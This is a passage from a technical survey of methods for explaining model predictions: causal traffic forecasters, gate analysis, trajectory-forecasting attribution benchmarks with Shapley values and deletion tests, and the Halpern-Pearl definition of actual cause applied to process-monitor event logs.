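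Liu and colleagues show why one condition is not enough. A set of events with a perplexity of 10 would pass the first condition even if the remaining events had a perplexity of 9.5 and so predicted the future better. They call such a set an irrational explanation. In their tests on data from Twitter, Stack Overflow and Yelp, using either condition alone produced irrational explanations at every threshold.

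The two conditions together rule this out, but the resulting explanations are often long. For Stack Overflow, with 50 past events and 15 to predict, CFF needed 26.1 events on average. A search that adds the most useful event at each step needed 27.7, and random selection needed 44.7. The length also depends heavily on the thresholds. With the first at 0.9, lowering the second from 0.6 to 0.3 increased the average from 24.7 events to 32.1, and at 0.01 the explanation included almost the whole history. An expert who calls an event "necessary" on this basis should therefore state both thresholds.

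CFF also requires the events that followed, because perplexity measures how well the model predicted them. This favors explanations that leave out events that misled the model, as training on true labels does in DyGNNExplainer. On Yelp, with 25 past events and 10 to predict, predictions from the explanation alone were slightly closer to what happened than predictions from the full history. Liu and colleagues suggest that CFF removed noise, but the removed events may have caused the model's errors.

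## Forecasting road traffic: comparing the model's links with the road

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real heart recording. Traffic forecasting allows a partial check, because sensors record how many vehicles pass and how fast they go, and an analyst can compare the links in a forecasting model with those measurements. Some researchers obtain these links by building causal assumptions into the forecaster, while others derive them from a trained model by measuring how much information passes between sensors.

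### The causal graph of CaST

*Deciphering Spatio-Temporal Graph Forecasting* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents CaST, a forecaster for networks of sensors. In its causal graph, recent readings (X) affect future readings (Y), and two confounders affect both. The temporal environment (E) covers conditions that change over time, such as weather and events. The spatial context (C) is everything around a sensor, including nearby sensors that have no causal connection with it.

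Xia and colleagues assume for simplicity that E and C are independent. This leaves out events such as a football match, which happens at a particular time and changes traffic mainly around the stadium.

They want to estimate P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of future traffic Y if someone set the present traffic to X. For the confounder E, they use the back-door formula, which averages over E's states. They consider this impractical for C because every sensor has different surroundings, so they use front-door adjustment instead.

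### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment can correct for a confounder that nobody has recorded. It requires a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

Suppose traffic on a ring road is heavy on half of all evenings. Heavy traffic can cause a queue at the exit to the city centre, and the queue can jam the centre. Football matches, which nobody has recorded, bring extra traffic to both the ring road and the centre. A queue forms on 75% of evenings with heavy ring-road traffic and on 25% of those with light traffic. The table shows how often the centre jams.

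| Ring road | Queue at the exit | No queue |
|---|---|---|
| heavy | 82% | 42% |
| light | 58% | 18% |

Overall, the centre jams on 0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 42 = 72% of heavy evenings and 0.25 × 58 + 0.75 × 18 = 28% of light ones. Part of this 44-point difference comes from the matches.

To remove that part, we first need the ring road's effect on the queue. Matches affect the queue only through the ring road, so the recorded 75% and 25% already give this effect.

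Next we need the effect of the queue on the centre. Evenings with a queue are more often match evenings, so we correct for this by averaging over the state of the ring road. The centre would jam on 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 58 = 70% of evenings if there were always a queue, and on 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 18 = 30% if there were never one.

Combining the two effects gives 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60% for heavy ring-road traffic and 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40% for light. The ring road therefore raises the chance of a jam by 20 points, not 44. In general, with mediator M,

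P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here x′ runs over all the values X can take. The formula is valid only if X affects Y entirely through M, no unrecorded common cause links X with M, and X blocks every path through which a common cause links M with Y. If match traffic also queued at the exit without using the ring road, the answer would be wrong.

### From the formulas to a neural network

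CaST first encodes each sensor's readings and splits the result into an environment part, meant to capture slow, general changes, and an entity part, meant to capture local and periodic patterns. A training penalty discourages the entity part from containing information about the environment.

The environment part implements the back-door adjustment. CaST learns a codebook, a short list of vectors that each represent one type of environment. The traffic version has 20 vectors. During training, CaST replaces a sensor's environment part with the nearest vector. During testing, it uses a weighted mixture of the vectors, so it can represent an unfamiliar condition as falling between familiar ones.

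CaST computes X\*, the mediator for the front-door adjustment, from the entity part. For every pair of linked sensors, it takes their distance, the correlation between their readings, and the similarity of one series to delayed versions of the other. It lets changes spread from one link to adjacent links. For example, if an accident cuts off traffic from one road, a larger share of the traffic at the next junction comes from the other roads. CaST converts the results into "causal strengths" and uses these to combine each sensor's data with its neighbours'. The final layers predict future traffic from X\* and the environment.

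Neither component computes its formula. The back-door formula weights each environment by how often it occurs overall, but CaST's weights depend on the current readings. If the readings look like a rainy morning, rainy environments get more weight. This makes sense for a forecast, which predicts what will follow the observed traffic, but the result is closer to P(Y | X) than to P(Y | do(X)).

The front-door formula averages over other possible inputs x′, but CaST does not. X\* is also unsuitable as a mediator in the world, because CaST calculates it from the readings and it doesn't affect any car. In the ring-road example, queues occurred in both heavy and light traffic, so we could separate the effect of queues from the effect of traffic volume. But X\* has only one value for each input, so the data don't contain the combinations that the formula requires.

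The model computes its causal strengths from distance and similarity, which training adjusts to improve the forecast, so a shared cause such as rain can raise them. *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026) describes another forecaster that replaces distances with a graph built from Granger tests, but hidden common causes can also distort the results of those tests.

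### Does better accuracy support a causal reading?

Xia and colleagues tested CaST on traffic flow in San Bernardino, measured every five minutes by 170 detectors, and on hourly air pollution data from Beijing and Guangzhou. CaST predicted the next 24 time steps from the previous 24. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Data | CaST | Best of nine rivals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, San Bernardino | 16.44 | 17.06 | 3.6% |
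| Air, Beijing | 22.90 | 23.43 | 2.3% |
| Air, Guangzhou | 12.36 | 12.43 | 0.6% |

CaST's lead in forecasting traffic is largest in the middle eight steps, at 0.77, and almost disappears in the last eight, where its error is 18.47 and the next-best model's is 18.49. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, three other models do better than CaST in those last steps.

A model's accuracy could support a causal reading if the model stayed accurate when conditions changed. A correlation due to a confounder may disappear when the confounder changes, while the effect of one road on the next remains. A model that relies on causes should then lose less accuracy than one that relies on correlations.

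CaST's traffic experiment hardly tests this, because the data cover July and August 2016 and the test set is a tenth of them, about six days. *Unveiling the Inflexibility of Adaptive Embedding in Traffic Forecasting* (2024) objects that researchers had tested CaST and a similar method only on artificial changes or over short periods.

The Beijing data do include a change of season, since CaST was trained on January to August and tested on November and December. One codebook vector associated with low temperature and high pressure became more common in the test months, although CaST received no weather data. So CaST can detect something like the season from pollution readings. However, removing the environment component, which is meant to handle changing conditions, increased the error only slightly, which suggests that it contributes little to CaST's accuracy.

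Even a stronger result would not settle whether the model's links are causal. Some non-causal patterns are very stable, such as two roads filling up at the same hour every morning, and causal relations can change, for instance when a city opens a new highway. For this reason, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the idea of constant relations in traffic "inherently ill-defined" in *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*.

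Researchers trained leading forecasting models on Californian data and tested them on the same sensors in the same weeks a year later. They also trained models on New York traffic speeds from spring 2019 and tested them on speeds from 2020 to 2022. The leading models became much less accurate, but a simple network that ignored all links between sensors stayed about as accurate as before. That network doesn't represent how one road affects another, so its robustness can't be evidence that it found such effects.

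### Policies and accidents as interventions

Later designs use data that include actual interventions. *STOAT* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Suppose daily infections fall from 100 to 60 in a country that closes its schools, and from 90 to 80 in one that doesn't. The second country's fall of 10 suggests that the first would have fallen to 90 without the closures, so their estimated effect is 30 fewer infections a day. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the closures infections would have changed by the same amount in both countries.

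STOAT adds a distance-weighted term for infections in other countries, along with other factors such as vaccination. It then subtracts the estimated effect from the data and trains a forecaster on the result. Yang and colleagues applied it to COVID-19 cases in six countries, not to traffic.

The factors also include the number of patients in intensive care, which is partly a consequence of infections, and an index of how strict policies were, which measures the intervention itself. Adjusting for these can distort the estimated effect.

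STOAT's best version forecast ten days ahead with an error of 0.412, compared with 0.465 for the best competing model. Its error was 0.420 without the links between countries and 0.423 without the additional factors, so each accounts for about a fifth of the improvement or less. Five days ahead, the same version was slightly more accurate without the factors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that STOAT assumes fixed relations between places and helps less when causal signals are weak.

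In *CASTANET*, Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to accidents on about 2,000 road segments in Tokyo. They want to forecast queues, but also point out that operators need to know whether a queue would have grown without the accident, which a court might also ask. Accidents are more common in certain traffic conditions, so a model given accident records may attribute a queue that was already forming to an accident.

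CASTANET therefore learns a summary of recent traffic from which it can predict queues but can't easily tell whether an accident has just happened. It then adds the accident and predicts the queue. But training may remove too much from the summary, such as how heavy the traffic was. If heavy traffic causes both accidents and queues, the model can't correct for it without that information.

The causal claim also requires that nothing outside the recorded history influences both accidents and later queues. Rain influences both, but the inputs that Kitahara and colleagues list don't include weather. They also assume that a segment's queue depends on whether that segment had an accident, although a crash on the next segment can lengthen it too. Accidents occur in only 0.01% of the samples, so there is little data for comparing similar situations with and without an accident.

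CASTANET's queue forecasts had 4.0% less error than the best existing method. After accidents, they had 10.1% less error than the best reduced version of CASTANET. These figures measure how closely the forecasts matched what happened. They can't confirm how much delay an accident caused, because nobody observed the same road at the same moment without the accident. *Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Causal Models* (2025) estimated effects from 1,943 events in Chicago traffic and found that the estimates were sensitive to the assumed causal structure. An expert who uses such a model to blame an accident for a delay should report how the answer changes under other plausible causal structures.

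### Attention and gates

Many traffic forecasting models contain graph attention layers, which update each sensor's internal state using the states of its neighbours, weighted by learned coefficients. Researchers often interpret these coefficients as the influence of one place on another.

Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, replace attention with one learned table of links between all pairs of sensors, and interpret clusters in the table as groups of related roads. Their model's forecasts were at least 21% better than a comparable attention model's for Shenzhen and 6% better for Los Angeles. But each pair of sensors gets one value for both directions, apart from a later rescaling of the rows, and the table doesn't change over time, so it can't show which way congestion spreads or how long that takes.

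A gate gives a more detailed reading. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, added gates to ST-MetaNet, an existing forecaster. At every sensor and time step, the gate ρ sets

new state = (1 − ρ) × own state + ρ × combined state of the neighbours

With ρ = 0.4, 40% of the new state comes from the neighbours, but the neighbours don't necessarily account for 40% of the forecast. If the two states are identical, every value of ρ gives the same result.

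Li and colleagues used data from all of 2019 from 498 detectors on England's main roads. The model predicted volume and speed half an hour ahead from the previous six hours of data. They compared the model's gates with the traffic flow measured at the same detectors, expecting busy roads to depend more on adjacent ones. Measured flow doesn't rely on opinion, unlike human labels of which road users are relevant.

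The gates were higher where traffic was heavier. On a Monday in November, the rank correlation between gate and flow was 0.46 at 09:44, 0.73 at 15:44 and 0.86 at 21:44. The correlation with distance from London, which should not matter, stayed between −0.19 and 0.19. Gates were also higher at 09:44 on Monday than at the same time the following Sunday, but only by 0.014 on an average of about 0.38.

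Li and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. The model calculates the gate partly from the sensor's own state, which includes the sensor's recent traffic volume. A gate that rose with volume would therefore show the same correlation even if it were unrelated to reliance on neighbours.

### Closing a gate and removing a layer

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the information that passes through the gates. The model has two graph layers, one in the encoder, which reads the history, and one in the decoder, which produces the forecast. In one test, they penalised open gates with increasing strength. In another, they removed the graph layers and retrained the model. The table shows the mean error for volume.

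| Version | Error, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|
| both layers, no penalty | 124.3 |
| both layers, encoder gates almost closed | 118.1 |
| both layers, all gates almost closed | 118.3 |
| encoder layer removed | 118.3 |
| decoder layer removed | 117.8 |
| both layers removed | 127.8 |

When the encoder gates were almost shut, the volume forecasts improved and the speed forecasts became slightly worse, even though the average encoder gate without a penalty was 0.386, which suggests substantial reliance on neighbours. The model needs at least one of the two layers, and it can work with either.

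Closing all the gates also gives a different result from removing both layers, by 9.5 vehicles per hour. Li and colleagues explain that information from neighbours had already shaped the rest of the model before the gates closed. The order in which the gates close doesn't show which layer matters more, because 12 of every 13 penalised values belong to the encoder.

These results have considerable limits. Li and colleagues trained each version once and stopped before the error had settled, so they don't interpret differences below about 4 vehicles per hour. With another type of gate, keeping both layers was best for three of the four interval lengths they tried. They measured gate closure for only one day, a Sunday. The study covers one network, one year and one family of models, and doesn't compare the results with those of an established explainer.

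They conclude that a gate value offers only a hypothesis about what the architecture needs, and that measuring this need requires retraining the model without the layer. Retraining is useful to someone designing a forecaster. But an investigator of a disputed forecast has to explain the model that made it, and retraining produces a different model. The appropriate test for the investigator is to change the neighbours' readings and rerun the original model.

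### A jam that moves upstream

A link's direction and delay allow a more specific comparison with the road. Suppose sensor B is 2 km downstream of sensor A, and a jam that starts at B spreads back towards A at 15 km/h. The jam reaches A after 8 minutes, so in five-minute data a link from B to A should have a delay of one or two intervals. An investigator would have to measure the actual speed on the road in question.

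A strong link from B to A with no delay suggests a shared cause, such as the morning rush filling both places at once. The investigator could check this by looking at jams at unusual times. If a crash at B at eleven o'clock slows traffic at A about 8 minutes later, the time of day is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

The direction matters because cars driving from A to B at 90 km/h take only 80 seconds. A surge at A can therefore reach B within the same five-minute interval, so a link from A to B with no visible delay may be real. The half-hour intervals in the English study are too long to distinguish these cases, since the jam would cover 7.5 km in one interval.

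It is also important to decide in advance which result would count against the model. Xia and colleagues report that CaST's link from one Beijing station to another south of it grew stronger during a south wind, and they attribute this to the wind carrying pollution southward. By the usual convention, a south wind blows from the south and carries pollution northward, so either they meant a north wind or the link grew stronger against the wind.

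A link with the right direction and delay supports the explanation, because an arbitrary set of links would rarely match the road so well. But it doesn't show that the model used the link. Suppose the jam forms at B at 8:00 every weekday and reaches A at 8:08. A model that receives the time of day can predict the jam at A from that alone. An explainer that calculates links from recorded traffic would still find one from B to A with a delay of 8 minutes.

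To test whether the model used readings of slow traffic at B to forecast traffic at A, the investigator can replace those readings with normal ones and rerun the model. If the forecast for A changes, the model used B. If it stays the same, either the model did not use B or another input, such as the time of day, was enough on its own to produce the same forecast.

A model can also rely on a link that doesn't exist on the road. If changing B's readings immediately changes the forecast for A, a correct explanation has to include that link, even if it is physically implausible. An investigator who rejected the explanation because the link was implausible would discard evidence that the model was faulty.

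## Predicting where a vehicle will go: which road users mattered

Road sensors can confirm that a jam spread from one place to another, but no instrument records that a driver slowed because of a particular cyclist. So some researchers have tested whether a model responds to the right road users by comparing it with human judgements about who influenced whom.

Trajectory forecasting models take the recent positions of a target vehicle and of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it, usually with a map, and predict where the target will go over the next few seconds. Several futures are normally possible, so most models return a few paths, each with a probability. A self-driving car needs these forecasts to plan its own route.

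### Neighbours that made no difference

By 2021, many forecasting models had components designed to represent how road users react to each other. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested whether the models used them. They calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour, but divided up the forecast's error instead of the forecast itself, so a neighbour's value is the average amount by which its presence makes the forecast more accurate. To remove a neighbour, they cut its link to the target in the model's internal graph. They then took the most helpful neighbour's value in each scene and averaged these values over all scenes.

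On three common datasets of pedestrians and traffic, the neighbours' scores were close to zero, about the same as for a random road user copied into the scene from another time or place. Trajectron++, a leading model of the time, had an average error of 0.49 metres on the driving dataset nuScenes, with or without neighbours. On recordings of professional basketball, however, removing the other players and the ball increased the model's error by 36%. The model could therefore learn to use interactions, and Makansi and colleagues conclude that the common datasets are poor tests of this ability.

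They also warn that a Shapley value near zero does not show that a neighbour had no influence on the target, because the model may not have learned to use that influence. Such a value reveals a fault in the model only if one already knows, from a source other than the Shapley values, that the neighbour mattered.

### Asking people who mattered

For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had human labellers watch 20-second recordings made by Waymo's autonomous vehicles and mark every road user who was "causal" to the recording vehicle. The instructions defined a causal road user as anyone whose "presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way".

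Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Labellers who were unsure had to mark the road user. Both rules favour marking because the later test removes every unmarked road user, and its results would be misleading if one of them had influenced the vehicle. Even so, only 13% of road users on average were marked. All five labellers agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one labeller.

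A mark from one person in five is much weaker evidence than marks from all five. The published labels record who marked each road user, so anyone using them can require more people to agree.

The labels also don't fully match the prediction task. Labellers judged what would influence a human driver, but the path to be predicted is an autonomous vehicle's, and it may respond to other things. Each label also covers the whole 20 seconds, while each test example lasts 9.1 seconds, so a cyclist who mattered only at the end still counts as causal in an example taken from the beginning.

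### Removing road users from the scene

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted road users from the input and reran the models. They measured error as minADE, the minimum average displacement error. If the model returns paths p₁ to p_K, and y is the recorded path at T moments, then

minADE = min_k (1/T) Σ_t ‖ p_k,t − y_t ‖

The minADE is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the K predicted paths. Here K was 6, so minADE doesn't measure the other five paths, although a self-driving car may have to plan for them too.

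Averaging over scenes can hide what a deletion does. If the error grows by 0.3 metres in one scene and shrinks by 0.3 in another, the average change is zero. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change over all n scenes, whatever its direction:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ_i | minADE_i after deletion − minADE_i before deletion |

The table gives the results for three models trained only to predict the recording vehicle. The last three columns show Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original error.

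| Model | Error with everyone present (m) | Error without non-causal road users (m) | All non-causal deleted | As many non-causal as causal deleted | All causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |

Deleting all non-causal road users raised the average error of MultiPath++ by only 5%, but the typical change in a single scene was 37.5% of the original error. Across all six model versions, this typical change ranged from 25 to 38%. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) cites the result as showing that many forecasters are overly sensitive to non-causal objects.

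Much of this sensitivity comes from deleting so many road users. On average 87% of them are non-causal, so deleting them all nearly empties the street, and the training data may include few such streets. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the change fell to between 8 and 16%.

They also suggest that models use other vehicles to infer where the road is. In one example, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road after the deletion. If parked cars had kept those paths straight, the cars were causes of the model's predictions even though they had not influenced any driver.

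Deleting the causal road users made the forecast of MultiPath++ more accurate in 42.7% of scenes. This can happen even if the labels are right, because any deletion shifts the predicted paths a little and sometimes brings one of them closer to the recorded path by chance. Chance alone should improve the forecast in about half of the scenes, and deleting an equal number of non-causal road users improved it in 49.6%. The lower figure for causal road users suggests that they provide some useful information. The model can also recover part of this information from the target's past motion, since a car that has begun to brake for a pedestrian is still braking in the input after the pedestrian is deleted.

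### Two pedestrians on one crossing

The benchmark assumes that the recorded path would have stayed the same without the non-causal road users. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that labellers judge road users one at a time but the test removes them in groups.

Suppose two pedestrians, P and Q, are standing on a crossing, and an approaching car stops in front of them. At one-second intervals, the car is 8, 12, 12, 12 and 12 metres from its starting point. If the crossing had been empty, it would have been at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres. Either pedestrian alone would have stopped the car, so a labeller who asks, for each pedestrian, whether the car would have driven differently without that pedestrian will answer no both times and mark neither as having mattered.

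The test now deletes both pedestrians. A perfect model predicts that the car will stop if either pedestrian is there and drive on if neither is. Its error is zero before the deletion. Afterwards it predicts the free path, which differs from the recorded one by 2, 8, 18, 28 and 38 metres, or 18.8 on average. The benchmark counts this difference as excessive sensitivity to non-causal road users, although the real car would have done what the model predicted, and it would pass a model that always predicted a stop.

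Rahimi and colleagues write that group removal can make a model seem more robust than it is. It does so for the model that always predicts a stop, but it makes the better model seem less robust than it is.

Labellers would probably have marked both pedestrians in such an obvious case, since the instructions told them to mark anyone they were unsure about. Roelofs and colleagues cite two pedestrians blocking a car as a reason to prefer human labels to an earlier method that removed one road user at a time. The objection matters more for larger and less conspicuous groups. It also applies to chains of influence, which labellers did not have to trace. If the vehicle was waiting behind a queue of five cars, they only had to mark the car directly in front. The test then deletes the other four, and a model that predicts the remaining car will drive off is again penalised for a sensible forecast.

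To measure such effects, Rahimi and colleagues simulated between 8 and 18 pedestrians who avoid collisions with one another. In a simulation, researchers can delete a pedestrian and see what the others would have done. A simulated pedestrian often changed course when more than two neighbours were deleted together, even if deleting any one of them alone made no difference.

Rahimi and colleagues also compared the effect that six forecasting models predicted from removing each neighbour individually with the effect in the simulation. The models' errors were 7 to 24 times smaller for non-causal neighbours than for causal ones. They take this as evidence that current models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, but it is weak evidence, because a model that ignored all neighbours would make almost no error about those who have no effect. AutoBots, one of the best of the six, tended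 to underestimate the effects of neighbours, especially those who influenced the target through someone else.

### Super Agents and Confounding Agents

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, applied the method of Makansi and colleagues to newer models. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on a fifth of the Waymo data. They trained each of these four models five times, changing the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. A fifth model, BeTop, predicts the paths of two vehicles together, and they trained it three times on the full Waymo data.

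Jost and colleagues estimated a Shapley value for each road user near the target, measuring its contribution to the negative log-likelihood. This error measure is low if the model gave the recorded path a high probability, so a negative Shapley value means that the road user improved the forecast. They call such road users Super Agents and those that made the forecast worse Confounding Agents. The second name is unfortunate because these road users need not be confounders in the sense of common causes.

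The insertion test starts with an empty scene and adds the neighbours one by one, beginning with the most helpful. For QEANet, the error falls until all the Super Agents are present, then rises as the rest are added. The table shows minADE in metres at the start, lowest point and end of the test. The two datasets use different forecasting periods, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Data | No neighbours | Super Agents only | All neighbours |
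|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | Waymo, two vehicles | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

With QEANet, the Super Agents reduce the error by 0.155 metres and the remaining neighbours add back 0.092, so about 60% of the gain is lost. Jost and colleagues write that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out, which is a fair description of QEANet, but MTR and EDA lose only about 3% of the gain.

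Even the large loss is partly due to hindsight. If every neighbour shifted the forecast in a random direction, about half of the shifts would happen to bring it closer to the recorded path. Keeping only those neighbours would improve the forecast, even though none of them carried any information. Jost and colleagues point out that they could identify the Super Agents only because they knew the true path. A car on the road would not know that path in advance, so it could not achieve the low error in the middle column by choosing which neighbours to ignore.

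The new results also differ from those of 2021. Makansi and colleagues used the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours could not have cancelled it out. Strong Super Agents on nuScenes would have put Trajectron++'s score well above zero. The newer models probably respond more to their surroundings.

### Five trainings, five sets of helpful neighbours

Jost and colleagues then tested how consistently each road user was helpful. First they ran a single trained QEANet five times with different random numbers, because its forecasts depend partly on chance. Most road users were helpful in nearly all of the runs or in hardly any. Then they compared the five versions of QEANet trained with different seeds. These versions share their design and data and are about equally accurate, but they disagreed about who was helpful almost as much as five coin tosses would, which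 all agree in 6% of cases and split three to two in 63%.

The agreement within one model rules out the simplest explanation for the disagreement between models, that the Shapley estimates are too noisy. But the comparison considers only whether each value is positive or negative. If a distant parked car improves the forecast by a millimetre in one version and worsens it by a millimetre in another, that counts as much as a disagreement about a cyclist directly ahead. The versions may agree more often about the few neighbours with large effects.

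Jost and colleagues also compared the five trained versions of MTR with the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Road users marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. The effects of unmarked road users followed the random pattern. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritize the road users that matter.

Their own deletion test is evidence against this conclusion. Deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7%, and deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 12.7%. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. Both models therefore respond far more to the small group that people consider important, whereas in the 2022 study the two deletions had similar effects on MultiPath++. The Shapley values show only that responding to a causal road user often fails to bring MTR's forecast closer to the recorded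 path.

### Limiting the information about neighbours

As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck to each model. This component compresses what the model knows about the neighbours before the rest of the network can use it. Training minimises

−I(Y; T₁ | X₂) + β I(X₁; T₁ | X₂)

X₁ is the information about the neighbours, T₁ is its compressed version, X₂ is the target's past and Y is the target's future path. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. The first term rewards T₁ for helping to predict Y beyond what the target's past reveals. The second penalises all the information T₁ retains, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective requires no human labels.

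On all scenes, the component reduced MTR's minADE from 0.673 to 0.664 metres and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640. QEANet improved from 1.053 to 1.042, but it improved by a similar amount when it received no neighbours at all, so better use of neighbours can't be the reason. The minADE rose from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop and from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer, although LAformer's negative log-likelihood improved.

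The models also became less sensitive to deletions. For MTR, the effect of deleting non-causal road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, which is an improvement if the labels are right. But the effect of deleting causal ones also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1%, and a model should be sensitive to those deletions. When the researchers added noise to the recorded positions, LAformer's error changed only a third as much as before. This is useful, but it does not show that the model had learned which road users matter.

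The bottleneck strengthened some attributions. Among the causal road users that helped the predictions of all five versions of MTR, the average attribution went from about −0.5 to about −3. But the versions' attributions agreed no more than before, and causal road users were helpful no more often. Jost and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't teach a model to distinguish causal from non-causal neighbours.

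### A contribution to accuracy is not a reason for the forecast

Calculating these Shapley values requires the true outcome, and the values can change with the outcome even if the forecast stays the same. At the crossing with two pedestrians, the perfect model predicts that the vehicle will stop. Its error is zero if one or both pedestrians are present, but would be 18.8 metres if both were removed. The Shapley values divide this 18.8-metre reduction in error equally, so each pedestrian gets −9.4 and is a Super Agent.

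Now suppose the driver was looking at a phone and drove on without braking. The model receives the same input and again predicts a stop, for the same reasons. But the recorded path is now the free one, so the error is 18.8 metres with the pedestrians and zero without them. Each pedestrian gets +9.4 and becomes a Confounding Agent. After an accident, this reversal would mislead someone who wants to know why the model predicted a stop, because the pedestrians caused that forecast whatever the driver did next.

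To explain a forecast, one should compare it with the forecast the model makes after a deletion, not with the outcome. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?* with Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes and fill in the background. For each removal, they took the mean of several sampled paths with and without the object, then measured the average distance between the two mean paths.

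Removing an object made the model's best path more accurate, meaning closer to the recorded one, in 49.3% of 2,975 cases. Among the 360 objects whose removal shifted the path most, the size of the shift had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether accuracy improved or worsened. The change in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which objects influenced the model's choice of path.

Measuring the shift also has problems. When Panda and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank in their scene. They infer that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation between the sampled paths could also change the ranks. They tested the model on one still image with its other cameras blanked out, which is not how it would drive. Their preprint also has a placeholder where the figures for buses should be, so its numbers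 should be read with some caution.

### Explaining one deployed model

If five equally accurate models give different explanations, all of the explanations could still be right, because each model has its own weights and may respond to different things. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about retrained models in general, but notes that Shapley estimates can also vary on one fixed model. Jost and colleagues found consistent explanations within a single QEANet, which suggests that the differences in their case come mostly from the models.

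Other kinds of data show the same pattern. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that five models of students' behaviour, trained with different seeds, performed equally well but gave very different weight to the same features. Changing the explainer's seed made much less difference. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained networks in groups of 100 on images and tables of data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Even when networks gave the same answer for the same input, the attributions could credit different features. They conclude that equally accurate models are "not interchangeable", but warn that attributions alone do not establish how a network works internally, so different attributions do not prove that the causal mechanisms differ.

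If the manufacturer has replaced the vehicle's model with a retrained version, tests on the new version may identify different road users as having affected the forecast, even if that version is just as accurate and was trained on the same data. A replay therefore has to use the original model and, if that model samples its paths, the same random numbers. If deleting a cyclist then changes the forecast, that result can't be refuted by showing that other models give different results.

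Disagreement between equally accurate models limits what an explanation of one model's forecast can show about the driver. Suppose the deployed model's forecast depended on the cyclist, but the forecasts of four other versions did not. The cyclist is a cause of the deployed model's forecast. The model's accuracy does not prove that the cyclist also influenced the driver, because the other four versions were just as accurate without relying on the cyclist.

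*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score for how consistently models with equivalent predictions support the same explanation. A high score would make it more plausible that an explanation reflects a pattern in the data rather than an accident of training, although the pattern could still be only a correlation. A low score would not invalidate the explanation of the deployed model, but it would raise the question of whether the manufacturer knew which road users that model would respond to when it chose to deploy it. If the random seed used in training decided whether the model responded to a cyclist, ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed this.

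## Event logs: which step in a process was responsible for a prediction

If two pedestrians are each enough to make a car stop, removing one of them from the scene doesn't change the outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause is meant to handle situations like this. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies the definition to event logs, which list the steps in many cases of the same process, such as treating patients at a hospital.

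A trace is the sequence of steps, or events, in one case. A process monitor is a classifier that predicts from an unfinished trace how the case will end, for example whether a customer will complain. Yaacov and colleagues' tool, AC4PM, gives every event in a trace a score for its responsibility for the monitor's prediction. It uses only the names and order of the events, so it can take into account that a blood test was done but not the result.

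### Three conditions for an actual cause

Let M be a structural causal model, u its background values in this case, and φ the outcome. The events X = x are an actual cause of φ if they meet three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The events and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different and W had stayed as it was, the outcome would not have happened.
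- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and the arrows set variables to values. When W is empty and X is a single event, AC2 is the but-for test that lawyers use.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduced this version. Earlier versions allowed W to take values it didn't actually have. Under the original version, loading a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death from another gun.

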